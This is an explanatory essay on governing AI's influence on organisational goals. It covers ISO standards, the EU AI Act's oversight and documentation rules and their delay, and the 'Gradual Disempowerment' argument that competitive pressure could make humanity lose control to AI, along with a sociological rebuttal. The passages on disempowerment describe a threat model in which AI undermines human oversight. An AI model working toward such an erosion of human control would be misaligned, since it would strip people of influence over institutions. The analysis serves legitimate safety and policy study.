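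The words "if practicable" are helpful because they let an organisation keep an objective it can't reduce to a number. Top management must also make sure that AI objectives are compatible with the organisation's strategic direction, which is a form of re-anchoring. But if the hospital decides to compete for wealthy patients, its AI objectives have to fit that strategy, and the standard gives an auditor no basis for asking whether the strategy still fits the hospital's purpose or whether a language model suggested it.

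General standards on risk have a similar limitation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organisation therefore needs to know its objectives before it can identify its risks. If those objectives have drifted, it can follow the procedure and still protect the wrong thing. Wells Fargo, for instance, could have treated a fall in products per household as a risk to its strategy.

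Ziosi and colleagues' review, published in April 2026, places the setting of objectives in the planning stage, when an organisation decides which effects matter, whom to consult and how to measure success. These are objectives for the risk process, such as a rule that no single failure may cause a death. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, ties that process more firmly to people by defining risk in terms of harm to them, but such harm is only one of the things an organisation might care about.

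Existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, also mainly address narrow systems with a particular task. Ziosi and colleagues recommend looking beyond a system's intended use, because general-purpose AI can do many things. An AI office assistant might summarise meetings but also propose a new strategy. An organisation that had registered it only as a writing tool would not assess its influence on goals.

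### Human oversight and documentation in the EU AI Act

Unlike the ISO standard, the EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI used for listed purposes that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Act doesn't require overseers to check whether the output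 serves the organisation's mission.

Annex IV requires developers to document an AI system's intended purpose, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". This leaves a written record of the system's goal. If such a rule had covered Facebook's 2018 ranking, the company would have had to write down why a significant comment was worth 30 likes. Social media ranking is not on the high-risk list, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to disclose the main criteria their recommendation systems use and why some count for more.

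Neither Article 14 nor Annex IV applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The hospital's possible uses of AI show which decisions the high-risk rules cover.

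| What the hospital uses AI for | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes |
| Monitoring and evaluating nurses' performance | Yes |
| Proposing a target for the length of calls | Generally no |
| Drafting a five-year strategy | Generally no |

A system used to evaluate nurses by the length of their calls is high-risk, so a trained person has to oversee it. The language model that generated the idea for this measure generally isn't high-risk. The overseer might correct one nurse's unfair score but have no authority to question the call-length target itself.

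Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty, in force since August 2025, to document what a model is designed to optimise for, and regulators can ask to see this record. It would be little help in anticipating strategic advice, because developers train language models to predict text and to give answers that people or other models rate highly. A board couldn't have known from this record to expect a model to recommend differentiation.

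### Whether competition defeats the rules

Checking goals takes time, and a company that skips the checks may grow faster than its rivals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competitive pressure like this could contribute to humanity permanently losing its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seizes power or suddenly becomes much more capable.

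The argument begins with why such institutions serve people fairly well at present. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work, so they tend to serve people even without deliberate pressure. A government that relies on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. An economy that runs largely on people's work and purchases has to produce much of what they want.

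If AI replaces most of this work, people lose some of both kinds of influence. Strikers have less leverage, households have less to spend, and a government that taxes the profits of AI companies needs its citizens less. Existing bad incentives then meet less resistance. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for weaker rules. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but no longer direct the economy, from one in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

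Single organisations also depend on human work. Wells Fargo needed employees to open false accounts, and many refused or complained. AI agents with the same sales targets might have refused more consistently, or not at all, depending on how their developers had trained them. Either way, the bank would have lost the warnings it received from people who had to live with what they were doing.

Competition can change goals across an economy even if no organisation's goals drift. If two companies start at equal size, and one checks AI-generated goals carefully and grows by 5 per cent a year while the other doesn't check them and grows faster, the second will become the larger.

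| Yearly growth without checks | Careful company's share of their combined size after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 8% | 36% |
| 25% | 3% |

The careful company has kept its purpose in every case, but in the last one it hardly matters any more. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to become a serious disadvantage, possibly enough to make a firm uncompetitive. They give reasons for this but no measurements, and the outcome depends on how large the disadvantage is. Checks can also save money, as Starbucks Korea's skipped legal review suggests.

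### An objection from sociology

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh treat society as too passive. Both describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading every loop makes the danger worse. He points to several social mechanisms that could slow or redirect the process.

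People act on how they interpret a technology, even when they are mistaken. If workers blame AI for redundancies, they may organise against it, whether or not they are right. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that these revolts had little lasting direct effect, but many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the EU, China and the United States have very different institutions. This counts against the claim that disempowerment would be global.

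Early choices can also be hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, largely settled which width of track its railways would use. A legal requirement for human directors may last simply because so much else depends on it, which could help keep goal-setting with people. For the same reason, a company could also remain dependent on an AI system it bought before anyone had thought about the consequences.

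Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could itself cause a sharp break, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology reaches any such threshold. His objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth worldwide slide, but it answers the argument about competing firms less well, because that argument could hold in one industry even while people protest. The resistance he describes also depends on people noticing the change. Workers strike over lost jobs, but few people outside the library would notice a 3 per cent shift in staff hours.

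Europe's delay of its high-risk rules fits both accounts. Governments can write and rewrite such rules, but the EU postponed these partly to reduce burdens on business. The 2023 strike by American screenwriters is more encouraging. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI in writing, and because the agreement covered all the major studios, complying put none of them at a disadvantage to another. Delaware's requirement for human directors works similarly, since every corporation formed there has to meet it. A company that is alone in adopting Chin and colleagues' limit has no such protection from its rivals.
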